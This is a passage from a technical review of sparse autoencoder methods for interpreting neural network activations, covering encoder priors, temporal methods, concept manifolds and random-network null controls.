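Suppose a TopK encoder has six latents of length 1, one pointing at each cluster, and K is 1. At (1, 0), the latent pointing there scores 1 and the latents on either side score 0.5, so only the first is active. At (1.5, 2.6), that same latent scores 1.5, but the latent pointing at (1.5, 2.6) scores 3, so TopK sets the first to zero. The first latent is therefore active only on the inner cluster, and TopK finds a concept that ReLU misses.

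A ReLU encoder can also separate concepts that a TopK encoder does not. If one concept lies at (1, 0) and another at (3, 0), a ReLU latent with a threshold of 2 is active only on the far one. The TopK encoder gives both concepts the same latents, because they lie in the same direction. Many implementations subtract an offset before the encoder, which moves the point where the TopK regions meet, but the regions are still wedges.

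### SpaDE

Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE (sparsemax distance encoder) that can separate concepts by both direction and distance. Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, a point in activation space, and its score is −λ‖y − wᵢ‖², so latents with prototypes closer to y score higher. The activation rule, sparsemax, then replaces the list of scores with the nearest list of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1.

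If one prototype is closer to the input than all the others by more than 1/λ in squared distance, its latent is 1 and the rest are off. If the input is halfway between two prototypes and far from all the others, the latents of those two are each ½. The number of active latents can vary from input to input. In the example with six clusters, a prototype at the centre of each cluster separates them all when λ is 1, since the squared distance between the closest centres is 3.

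They trained all four kinds of SAE on the clusters, with 128 latents each, and scored each latent by how well its activity matched a cluster. Their measure, the F1 score, combines precision (the share of the latent's active inputs that belong to the concept) with recall (the share of the concept's inputs on which the latent is active):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

ReLU and JumpReLU had latents with a perfect score of 1 for an outer cluster, but none above 0.5 for an inner one. A latent that is active on an inner cluster and both its outer neighbours scores 0.5, because its recall is 1 and its precision is 1/3. SpaDE reached 1 on both kinds of cluster. TopK did somewhat poorly on both. Wedges can separate all six clusters, so training did not find the solution that TopK's assumption allows. Hindupur and colleagues used K between 4 and 64, and at high K the SAE represented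 all the data with two perpendicular latents.

All four SAEs had similar reconstruction errors. Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against sparsity, but *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a plot cannot show which concepts an SAE can find.

A second artificial dataset tested the assumption that every concept needs the same number of latents. It had five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters had about the same total variance but varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other SAEs used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters and reached 80 per cent on nearly all of them. With one choice of settings, SpaDE's number of active latents nearly equalled each cluster's dimension.

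They then tested the SAEs on two trained networks. The first was a small language model they had trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, with the parts of speech as concepts. SpaDE's best latents matched these concepts with an F1 score of 1, and ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. For SpaDE, they used the penalty that had worked on the artificial clusters, whereas for the other SAEs they took the best result from a range of settings. The second network was the image model DINOv2, with ten classes of photograph as concepts. SpaDE had the best-matching latents for every class and a perfect score for four, including the tench (a fish) and the French horn.

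These tests suit SpaDE because the concepts exclude one another, like the clusters in the artificial data, and SpaDE is close to a clustering method. The SAEs for DINOv2 had 200 latents for 768 dimensions, so they could not represent more features than dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues say that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts and that SpaDE has its own assumption, that concepts are separated by distance.

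A distance encoder has trouble with features in superposition because several can be active on the same input. Suppose a text is in French or German and is about law or cooking, and the layer adds one vector for the language and one for the topic. The activation vectors then form four clusters. SpaDE can place a prototype on each, but no prototype stands for French alone, because every French text also has a topic. Bhalla and colleagues prove more generally that when two concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces, any prototype that closely fits their sum must differ from either concept by roughly the size of the other's contribution. In their main comparison of SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, SpaDE explained about 62 per cent of the variance, while the other SAEs explained at least 84 per cent.

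### Independence from token to token

An SAE processes one activation vector at a time, but the vectors come from texts, in which each token follows from the ones before. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, derive what the training objective assumes about this order. For a text of T tokens, an SAE minimises

Σₜ ‖yₜ − W_dec zₜ‖² + λ Σₜ R(zₜ),

where R is the penalty and both sums run over the tokens. Read as Bayesian estimation, the penalty corresponds to a prior with density proportional to exp(−penalty). The exponential of a sum is a product, so

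P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × exp(−λR(z₂)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T)).

When a joint probability splits into one factor per token, the tokens are independent. Since every factor has the same form, each token's latents also come from the same distribution. Under this prior, the number of active latents therefore has the same distribution at the second token of a text as at the five-hundredth.

TopK has no penalty, but its fixed K also implies a prior that treats tokens as independent, because the rule applies to each token separately and favours no set of K latents over another. For BatchTopK, Lubana and colleagues replace the limit on the average number of active latents with an equivalent penalty per active latent, so the prior again has one factor per token. The L1 penalty also splits into one term per latent, so its prior treats the features within a token as independent too.

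A text that is in French at token 40 is almost certainly still in French at token 41. An SAE trained with an L1 penalty has no term in its objective that favors this continuity. The penalty is the same whether a French latent is active on both tokens or a French latent is active on one and an equally strong German latent on the other.

An SAE can still report features that are correlated across tokens despite this prior, because the encoder gives similar latents to neighbouring tokens with similar activation vectors. But it can miss a signal that is too weak to activate a latent. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines SAEs trained without any assumption about time and finds that the signal along a latent's direction persists in the activation vectors after the token that activated the latent. In an example with a lag of one token, the earlier latents were added to the reconstruction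 and their weights were mostly positive, so they still carried information about the next vector.

### Activation vectors along a text

Lubana and colleagues compared the prior with activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to see whether the vectors are stationary, meaning that their statistical properties stay the same throughout a text.

To measure dimensionality, they took the vectors at the same position in many texts, scaled them to length 1, and averaged the squared cosine over all pairs. Their estimate is the reciprocal of this average. If the vectors are spread evenly over d perpendicular directions, the average is 1/d and the estimate is d. The estimate rose steadily with position in the text. For comparison, they shuffled the positions within each text, which keeps the same vectors but destroys their order. In this stationary surrogate, the estimate stayed nearly constant.

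They conclude that later tokens need more concepts to explain them, but the measure doesn't establish this directly. Suppose every text had one active feature, chosen with equal probability from ten perpendicular features. The estimate would be 10, although each vector contained only one feature. A rising estimate could therefore mean that each vector contains more features, or that the features differ more from text to text at later positions. Either would contradict a prior that is the same at every position, but only an increase within each vector would make a fixed number of active latents too small.

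Another measurement compared each vector with those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. The pattern of similarity changed with position, which again contradicts stationarity. With 500 tokens of context, up to 80 per cent of the variance in a token's vector lay in the space spanned by the vectors before it.

Part of that 80 per cent follows from the size of the context. In Gemma-2-2B, 500 vectors can span 500 of the layer's 2,304 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would contain 22 per cent of an average vector's squared length. The calculation also uses the current vector to find the best combination of earlier ones, so it measures overlap and not how well the earlier vectors could forecast the current one. Even so, 80 per cent is far above 22 per cent, and that much overlap is hard to reconcile with independence between tokens.

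### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues propose a method, Temporal Feature Analysis, that splits each token's activation vector into a predictable part and a novel part, and assumes independence only for the novel part.

1. An encoder with a ReLU turns the current vector and all earlier ones into lists of latents.
2. An attention layer forms a weighted average of the earlier lists, giving more weight to tokens that match the current one. The result is the predictive code.
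3. The decoder converts this code into an activation vector and subtracts it from the current vector.
4. A TopK or BatchTopK SAE encodes the remainder as the novel code.
5. Training minimises the error of the two parts' combined reconstruction.

Only the novel code has to be sparse, so the predictive code can use many latents at once. Within a text, however, the predictive code's values vary along only about 20 to 30 independent directions, compared with roughly 400 for the novel code.

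On Gemma-2-2B, the method and a BatchTopK SAE both explained 79 per cent of the variance in activation vectors on web text and 75 per cent on computer code. On web text, the predictive part made up about 80 per cent of the method's reconstruction, measured by length, but explained only 17 per cent of the variance by itself, whereas the novel part explained 66 per cent. Much of the predictive part therefore seems to change little, so it adds to a vector's length but not to the variance.

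#### Garden-path sentences

Readers misread the grammar of some sentences at first. In "The old man the boat", "man" looks like a noun but is the verb. Lubana and colleagues used 50 such sentences, written by the language model GPT-5, and a clear version of each, such as "The sailors man the boat". They averaged the latents separately over the subject, verb and object, then compared the three averages.

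The similarities between these phrases changed sharply from the ambiguous sentence to the clear one with ordinary SAEs, but hardly changed with the predictive code. When a clustering algorithm grouped the words of a sentence by their latents, the SAE's groups matched the misleading reading and the predictive code's groups matched the correct one. But language models read from left to right, so the vector for "man" cannot contain any information about the words after it. A code that gives the right grouping may represent both readings at that point rather than just one.

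#### Stories

GPT-5 also wrote 50 short stories with abrupt changes of event and labelled where each event began. The predictive codes of two tokens were much more similar when both came from the same event, while ordinary SAE latents had low similarity either way. In a story from another collection, the SAEs mostly grouped tokens by word, so uses of "and" were close to each other wherever they occurred.

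A further test split the activation vectors of a story into slowly and quickly changing parts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictive code's similarity was 0.75 to the slow part and 0.18 to the fast part. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 on the slow part and 0.54 on the fast part, so they still captured some of the slow content.

#### Dialogue

For dialogue, Lubana and colleagues ran the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations through a version of Gemma-2-2B trained to follow instructions. The analysis methods had been trained only on the original model. On a two-dimensional map, the predictive code separated the user's words from the assistant's and moved smoothly from early tokens to late ones. Its path scored about 2 on a measure of winding, compared with 25 to 30 for the SAEs and the novel code.

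Some of this smoothness comes from the method. The predictive code is an average over earlier tokens, so it changes slowly whatever the text is about. A running average of ordinary SAE latents would be a natural comparison, since it would also trace a less winding path. The grouping by event and by speaker is better evidence because the labels came from outside the method. However, the event and the speaker also tend to stay the same from one token to the next.

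#### Editing the model's position on a grid

In one experiment, Lubana and colleagues tested whether the model uses what the predictive code contains. They assigned nine unrelated words to the nodes of a three-by-three grid and gave the model a random walk of about 500 tokens over it. Language models can learn the layout from such a walk and predict neighbouring words. A plot of the predictive codes showed the grid clearly, while the SAE latents showed it only in part.

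They then replaced the code for the last word with the code for another node. Replacing the predictive code changed the model's next-word predictions as the grid implied for four of the nine nodes. Two of those four also responded to a change in the novel code. None of the ordinary SAEs allowed such an edit.

The method worked less well in later layers. In layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B, about four-fifths of the way through the model, the novel part came to account for most of the reconstruction during training. Lubana and colleagues suggest that a model may discard context it no longer needs as it gets close to predicting the next token. If so, the ordinary SAE prior may be right for late layers but not for earlier ones.

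### Continuous concepts in pieces

Limiting the number of active latents also affects how an SAE represents a concept with a continuous range of values. Suppose a layer represents the time of the week as an angle, with Monday next to Sunday, and the strength of the concept as the distance from the centre. The activation vectors then fill a disc. If the SAE can use only one latent at a time, each latent reproduces a single ray. A vector at angle δ from the nearest ray loses a fraction sin²δ of its squared length, so keeping the loss below 5 per cent takes 14 latents, each covering about 26 degrees.

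Two moments an hour apart can then fall on different sides of a boundary and share no latents. Lubana and colleagues call this support switching, where the support is the set of active latents. They prove that if the reconstruction error is low, switching must occur whenever the vectors near some point vary in more than K dimensions, where K is the number of latents the SAE may use. A fixed set of K latents can produce only a flat K-dimensional region, which cannot cover a patch of higher dimension, so the SAE has to change the set somewhere in the patch to keep the error low.

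If two latents could be active at once, a total of four would be enough to reproduce the disc exactly, one for each end of two perpendicular axes. The active pair would still change from one quarter of the week to the next.

Real SAEs use far more than two latents per token, but all the concepts present share them. Bhalla and colleagues looked for continuous concepts in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B with sentences that varied one quantity, such as "They are {age} years old", where {age} runs over many values. Temperatures and ages lay along lines, days of the week around a circle, and years along a helix. They call such shapes concept manifolds and distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent one:

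- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole shape and is active for all of its values.
- In shattering, different latents cover separate stretches of the shape, as in the example with 14 rays.
- In dilution, many latents overlap, and no small group reconstructs the shape.

A test of this used 48 artificial shapes, mixed four at a time in 128 dimensions. TopK SAEs came closest to capture when K, the number of active latents, was about 4, and performed worse when it was lower or higher. In Llama, all five kinds of SAE in the main comparison were in the diluted regime, and reconstructing a shape took many more latents than the shape had dimensions. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so became active once every ten years, and others that responded to the decade.

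These results reflected the assumptions that Hindupur and colleagues had derived. When Bhalla and colleagues coloured the space around the days of the week by the most active latent, they found that the TopK SAE divided it by angle and the L1 SAE divided it with flat boundaries. The days form one circle in the model, but the borders between latents depended on the encoder.

A prior can also apply to groups of latents. Block-sparse methods group directions into small blocks, switch each block on or off as a whole, and let the values within an active block vary freely. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that this is the right prior for sums of low-dimensional shapes. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes a test with 128 known features, half of them straight lines and half curved, with four present at a time. On average, a single block explained 77 per cent of the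 variation in its matching feature, compared with 36 per cent for a single SAE latent.

The SAE was at a disadvantage in that comparison, because one latent can reproduce only a line. Grouping its latents after training raised its score to up to 65 per cent when the features were independent and 59 per cent when they were correlated. The blocks still scored higher, at 77 per cent in both cases, but the data were constructed as sums of a few low-dimensional shapes, which is what the block prior assumes.

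### Whether a better fit identifies the model's features

Measurements can show that a prior is wrong without showing which one should replace it. Activation vectors are clearly not independent from token to token, and several methods account for this differently. Temporal Feature Analysis separates what the context predicts from what is new. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes an earlier method that encourages some latents to have similar values on neighbouring tokens, and proposes training on the average vector of a whole passage instead. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a separate timescale for each feature. For images, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) applies the same Bayesian argument to neighbouring patches and derives an SAE with a spatial prior.

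These methods can return different features, and their reconstruction errors don't show which method to prefer. On web text, Temporal Feature Analysis and the BatchTopK SAE explained the same share of the variance with very different codes. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the independence of the novel part "is still an assumption".

A result that stays the same under different priors is better evidence about the network. Bhalla and colleagues compared several kinds of SAE and found that the directions of their latents matched only weakly. But the latents' activity along one concept manifold, such as the days of the week, showed a very similar arrangement of points across the SAEs. The choice of encoder therefore affected the individual latents much more than the shape they jointly represented.

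Some agreement is likely, since an SAE that reconstructs the activation vectors accurately must preserve their arrangement in some form. Principal component analysis, which has no sparsity prior, shows the same shapes in Llama's activation vectors, so the SAE's prior did not create them. The text may still have contributed to the shapes, because Bhalla and colleagues wrote sentences in which little varied except the chosen quantity.

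To test whether the model uses a shape, they moved its activation vector along the temperature curve and recorded its next-token probabilities after "which is". The probabilities of words from "freezing" to "hot" changed smoothly with position on the curve. The experiment did not use an SAE, so its result does not depend on any sparsity prior. The closest equivalent for Temporal Feature Analysis is the grid experiment, where the edit worked for four of nine nodes. Lubana and colleagues leave larger tests of this kind to future work. For stories, garden-path sentences and dialogue, the evidence so far shows that the predictive code matches distinctions people make, but does not establish that Gemma relies on that code.

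## Removing what the model learned: random networks and random dictionaries

A null model is a comparison from which an experimenter has removed what a method should detect. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so the signals in some places appeared by chance to predict the emotions in the photographs.

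*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a harder version of this problem. Correcting for multiple tests removes the apparent brain activity in the dead salmon. But a network with random weights can produce results far above chance, so researchers have to compare a trained network with random ones as well as with chance. Random networks take little compute to make. If a trained network beats all 20 randomised copies, the p-value is 1/21, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

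The comparison tests different things depending on what is randomised. Training an SAE as usual on a randomised language model tests whether a result depends on what the language model learned, while randomising part of the SAE and keeping the trained language model tests whether the result depends on what the SAE learned. Applying one random rotation to all activation vectors is a good null for claims about single neurons, but it removes nothing relevant to an SAE, which can fit the rotated vectors just as well by rotating its own weights.

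### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model. They used the Pythia models, which are transformers (the usual type of network for language) with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. Their SAEs were mostly TopK, with 64 latents per dimension and 32 active at a time, trained on 100 million tokens of text. They compared five versions of each model:

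- the trained model;
- the model at its starting weights, before any training;
- a re-randomised model, in which Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance replaced each trained weight matrix;
- a re-randomised model that kept its trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input;
- a control with all its trained weights, but with a fresh random vector at the input for every token, so that two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common.

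Heap and colleagues measured interpretability with a second language model, which read passages on which a latent was active and described what they had in common. They then gave it passages with some tokens marked, and it used the description to judge whether the marked tokens activated the latent. The score is the probability that a correctly marked passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 100 latents from each SAE.

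On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and the control scored near chance. On the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as models got larger. Explained variance was broadly similar for trained and random versions, and often far lower for the control. Heap and colleagues found similar results when they trained some of the SAEs on a billion tokens and when they varied the number of latents on Pythia-160M.

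The interpretability score also changed little with the quality of the SAE. On Pythia-1B, an SAE with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time reconstructed the activation vectors clearly worse than the standard SAE, but its latents had similar interpretability scores.

### Latents for single tokens

One measure did separate trained from random networks. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated it most strongly and calculated what share pᵢ of its total activity fell on each distinct token. The entropy of these shares is

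H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, it was generally lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers. The control had high entropy throughout because its latents responded to unrelated tokens.

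Examples from Pythia-6.9B show what low entropy means. In the model with all its weights re-randomised, a latent in layer 20 responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". In the version that kept its embeddings, a latent in layer 28 responded to the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". The passages for each latent share a token but are unrelated in meaning. The trained model also has such latents, including one for "Security" in layer 0. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an analysis of 3.5 million latents from five models, finds that single-token latents are concentrated in layer 0.

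Replies in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* attribute the similar scores to latents that respond to a single token. These are the easiest latents to describe, because the description only has to name the token. The data of Heap and colleagues support this. In the random networks, latents that responded to a wider range of tokens tended to have lower scores. Only the trained network had latents that combined a wide range of tokens with a high score. An average over 100 latents hides this difference because a latent for "Stark" counts as much as one for an abstract concept.

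The explanation may not cover every case, since some descriptions did not name the token. The description of the "Stark" latent, for example, was about people or things "having authority over something".

The same replies point out that this kind of control was not new. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer with random weights. They found many latents for single tokens, such as "file" and "nature", and others active on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical typesetting, for which they could find no sensible interpretation. They concluded that training gives the activation vectors a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would. Heap and colleagues note that interpretability scores did distinguish trained from random weights in that small model.

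Heap and colleagues also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues on transformers that process chess games, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because its concepts already occur sparsely in the text, as a rare word like "serendipitous" does. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

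### Structure from the text

A random network can have sparse activation vectors because its input is sparse. Each position in a text contains exactly one token. If x has a 1 for that token and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, and the columns of E are the token embeddings, the vector at the input is Ex. This is a single direction with a positive strength, so it fits an SAE's prior perfectly, whether E is trained or random.

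The first explanation that Heap and colleagues propose is that random networks preserve sparse structure in their input. If the input is Wx and a layer multiplies it by a matrix M, the result is

M(Wx) = (MW)x.

The feature strengths stay the same, and the dictionary changes from W to MW. The equation is not exact for a transformer's layers because they also contain nonlinear functions. In a small example, though, the output of a random ReLU network still showed the input's structure.

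Heap and colleagues' second explanation is that random networks create sparse structure or make it stronger. To test this, they generated vectors from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed both these vectors and Gaussian noise of matching mean and spread through a random two-layer network. They measured how sparse an SAE could be at a given explained variance. At the input, the SAE could be much sparser on the vectors made from features than on the noise. At the output, the difference was much smaller, which suggests that the random network made even the noise fairly sparse. Passing real word embeddings through a random network also made them easier to represent sparsely. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more for transformers.

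Their control helps separate the text's contribution from the prior's. It kept the trained model's weights and the same kind of SAE, with the same assumptions about sparsity and nonnegativity, and removed only the consistent vector for each token. Interpretability scores fell to near chance, so the prior and the network's design are not enough to produce latents that a language model can describe. The latents that remain after randomising the weights depend on regularities in the text. The prior may still affect how the SAE divides those regularities into latents, but this experiment doesn't measure that.

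*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Its example is a network with two inputs that always fall on a complicated curve. The network treats the inputs as independent and makes no use of the curve, but the curve still appears in a plot of its activation vectors. More generally, activation vectors are transformed inputs, so they contain patterns from the data that the network never learned to use.

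A random transformer is the extreme case, since it has not learned to use any pattern. In a trained model, a feature of the text can also be a feature the model uses. A language model has to represent the current token, so a latent for "Security" can be both. Because a similar latent would appear in a random network, the latent's existence is not evidence of learning, but that doesn't make the latent false.

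### Random parts inside the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model as it was and randomised parts of the SAE. They trained three baselines alongside ordinary SAEs:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Training adjusts only the rest of the SAE.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions. Training can change them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
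- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights that never change, and training adjusts the decoder.

Their summary scores compare a baseline with a fully trained SAE on four measures: 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing.

The interpretability score resembles that of Heap and colleagues. One language model describes a latent, and another uses the description to sort 100 passages into those that activate the latent and those that don't. The score is the share of passages the second model sorts correctly. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates texts with and without a known concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately a classifier can sort texts using that latent alone. Chance is 0.5 on both tests.

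Causal editing tests whether changing latents changes the right fact. The experimenters encode "Paris" in a sentence about France and replace some of its latents with those for "Tokyo". Ideally, the model's output then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

The pairs of scores combine different baselines. The 0.79 and 0.73 come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the 0.69 from the frozen decoder. No single baseline comes close on everything, as the full results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show (with 160 active latents):

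| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with three training runs for each kind of SAE. The fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and it was significantly better in 21 of 30 on sparse probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Their claim that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is therefore too strong for most of the results. Where the difference was not significant, three runs are too few to show that the SAEs were equally good.

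The causal editing scores on the two additional layers are hard to use. An edit that changed nothing would score 0 on the first part and close to 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5. The fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52. One frozen decoder on Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. The baselines are close to the trained SAEs on these layers because none of the edits worked well.

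### What the soft-frozen decoder can learn

A cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start lets a direction turn by 37 degrees. The new direction can be 0.8 times the random one plus 0.6 times any direction perpendicular to it. Almost any feature direction is nearly perpendicular to a given random one, since two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. A soft-frozen latent can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with practically any feature, far more than chance would give.

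Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature direction has a probability of less than 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within the permitted angle of any of the 73,728 random starting directions. The soft-frozen decoder therefore almost certainly cannot match the feature exactly. The calculation does not rule out the partial match of 0.6, which may be good enough for many purposes.

They also tested stricter limits. Raising the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered explained variance from 0.785 to 0.691, sparse probing from 0.659 to 0.637 and causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681. They take the small drops in the probing and editing scores as evidence that these two tests do not depend on learning the right directions.

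For causal editing, the comparison with a completely frozen decoder suggests the opposite. With uniformly random, fixed directions, the decoder scored 0.430 on explained variance and 0.562 on causal editing. Letting the directions move within the 0.95 limit closed about 60 per cent of the gap to the fully trained SAE in explained variance and 75 per cent in causal editing. At that limit, a direction can reach a cosine of 0.31 with a feature, about 15 times the typical value for random directions. The learned part of the directions, although small, therefore accounts for much of the soft-frozen decoder's success.

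Korznikov and colleagues based the limit of 0.8 on a normal training run. After a tenth of the training, a JumpReLU SAE already had an explained variance of 0.82, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with their random starting directions. They call this lazy training. It suggests that ordinary SAEs also get most of their reconstruction from modest changes to random directions, though the directions can keep changing after reconstruction has mostly stopped improving.

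### What the frozen decoder leaves free

The frozen decoder cannot learn directions, but the encoder still has about 170 million trainable weights. Interpretability and sparse probing scores both depend only on when and how strongly each latent activates, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder affects these scores only indirectly, by changing what the encoder must learn to reconstruct well. On sparse probing, a decoder with fixed, uniformly random directions scored slightly higher than the soft-frozen one (0.669 against 0.659).

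The frozen decoder's directions also contain some information about the model. For the main results, Korznikov and colleagues drew these directions from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as Gemma's activation vectors, so they tend to lie along the directions in which those vectors vary most. This raised explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570.

The frozen encoder is the more direct test because it randomises the activity itself. Only about 30 per cent of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90, so the score did distinguish this baseline from a trained SAE.

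Some of the frozen encoder's latents were still interpretable, and the baselines' best examples included descriptions such as words for kindness and positive traits. A random encoder direction picks out a region of activation space, and a trained language model tends to place similar texts in the same region, so even a random latent can respond to related texts. None of the three baselines removes what Gemma learned, so their scores don't measure how much an SAE would find in a model that had learned nothing.

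### Random directions in a wide dictionary

A dictionary of 73,728 uniformly random directions in 2,304 dimensions does not contain any that are close to useful ones by luck. The nearest one to any given direction has a cosine of only about 0.09 with it, an angle of 85 degrees.

A random dictionary reconstructs well because, as on the artificial data, the SAE can add up many directions that each point slightly towards the activation vector. The same estimate, applied to the nearest 160 of 73,728 random directions, gives an explained variance of about 0.41, close to the 0.43 measured for uniformly random directions. The frozen decoder can therefore reconstruct this well even if none of its directions resembles a feature.

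Luck contributes to sparse probing scores. The experimenter uses labelled texts to pick the best latent for each concept, and the best of tens of thousands will be much better than a typical one, even if all of them are random. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the size of the dictionary alone can inflate this score.

They also consider the possibility that a trained SAE represents a concept with a group of latents rather than one. Probing with five latents partly tests this. The best baseline was 3.0 to 7.9 per cent below the trained SAE, an advantage they regard as small. But in five of the six comparisons the gap was wider with five latents than with one, so the trained dictionaries seem to have somewhat more useful groups.

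### What similar scores can establish

If an SAE with fixed or nearly fixed random directions can score 0.87 on interpretability, a score of 0.90 doesn't show that a trained SAE has recovered the model's features. The trained SAE may still have found some of them, since two SAEs can get the same average score with very different latents, as the SAEs for trained and random transformers did. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE and looking at the gap on each test separately.

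Similar scores can also come from a test that is too noisy to detect a difference. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined the standard SAE tests by rerunning them on the same SAE with new random seeds, comparing their scores with the truth on artificial data, and checking whether they could distinguish SAEs at different stages of training. Two tests failed more than one of these checks, and Chanin advises against using them. One is spurious correlation removal, the test on which AbsTopK had its most consistent advantage over TopK. The other tests were also noisier than expected, so a difference of 0.03 between a baseline and a trained SAE is weak evidence either that the two are equal or that one is better.

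The closest thing to a published reply to the frozen baselines is an experiment in which learning made a clear difference. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses latents to match corresponding items, such as statements in formal mathematics or terms in different languages, and gives rare latents more weight. To check whether this weighting alone explained the results, the experimenters replaced the trained encoder with a random one that had the same 131,072 latents and the same sparsity. They decided in advance that the trained SAE had to be significantly better in at least 12 of 16 tests.

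The trained SAE did better than the random encoder in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. The measure was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The trained SAE's advantage was 0.10 to 0.55 in formal mathematics and 0.07 to 0.30 for terms from knowledge graphs and different languages. The random encoder did worse than the model's raw activation vectors on every task. The trained encoder had therefore learned something useful about meaning that a random one lacks. This does not show that each latent corresponds to a feature of the model, because matching compares the whole pattern of active latents.

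### After a method passes

Beating a null model rules out only the explanation that the null represents. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well and all do better than a random one. Two SAEs with different priors could both find more in Gemma than in a randomised copy and still disagree about its features.

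*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how much more support a claim needs after it passes a null control. The experimenters trained TopK SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They labelled each latent with the next token that was most over-represented when the latent was active, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common as usual. The nulls were random directions, latents with scrambled or noisy weights, and latents that were almost never active. The rule rejected all 16 nulls.

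They then took the 150 latents with the strongest association from each layer and removed each latent's contribution from the activation vectors, using text not used for the labelling. If a latent contributes specifically to predicting its labelled token, removing it should harm those predictions more than others. This happened for 45 per cent of the latents they could test, compared with 0.5 per cent of control latents with similar activity. The share ranged from 24 to 58 per cent across layers.

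A latent's association with a token was therefore informative, but for more than half of the latents the test did not confirm the stronger claim about how the model uses them. Some of those claims may still be true, because a network often has several routes to the same prediction, and when an experimenter removes one, another can compensate.

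## Changing the seed, the size and the data

An SAE starts training from random weights generated from a number called the seed. The seed is unrelated to the language model, so if an SAE finds the model's features, a different seed should lead to the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with two TopK SAEs for the sixth layer of Pythia-160M that differed only in their seed. Each had 32,768 latents and trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

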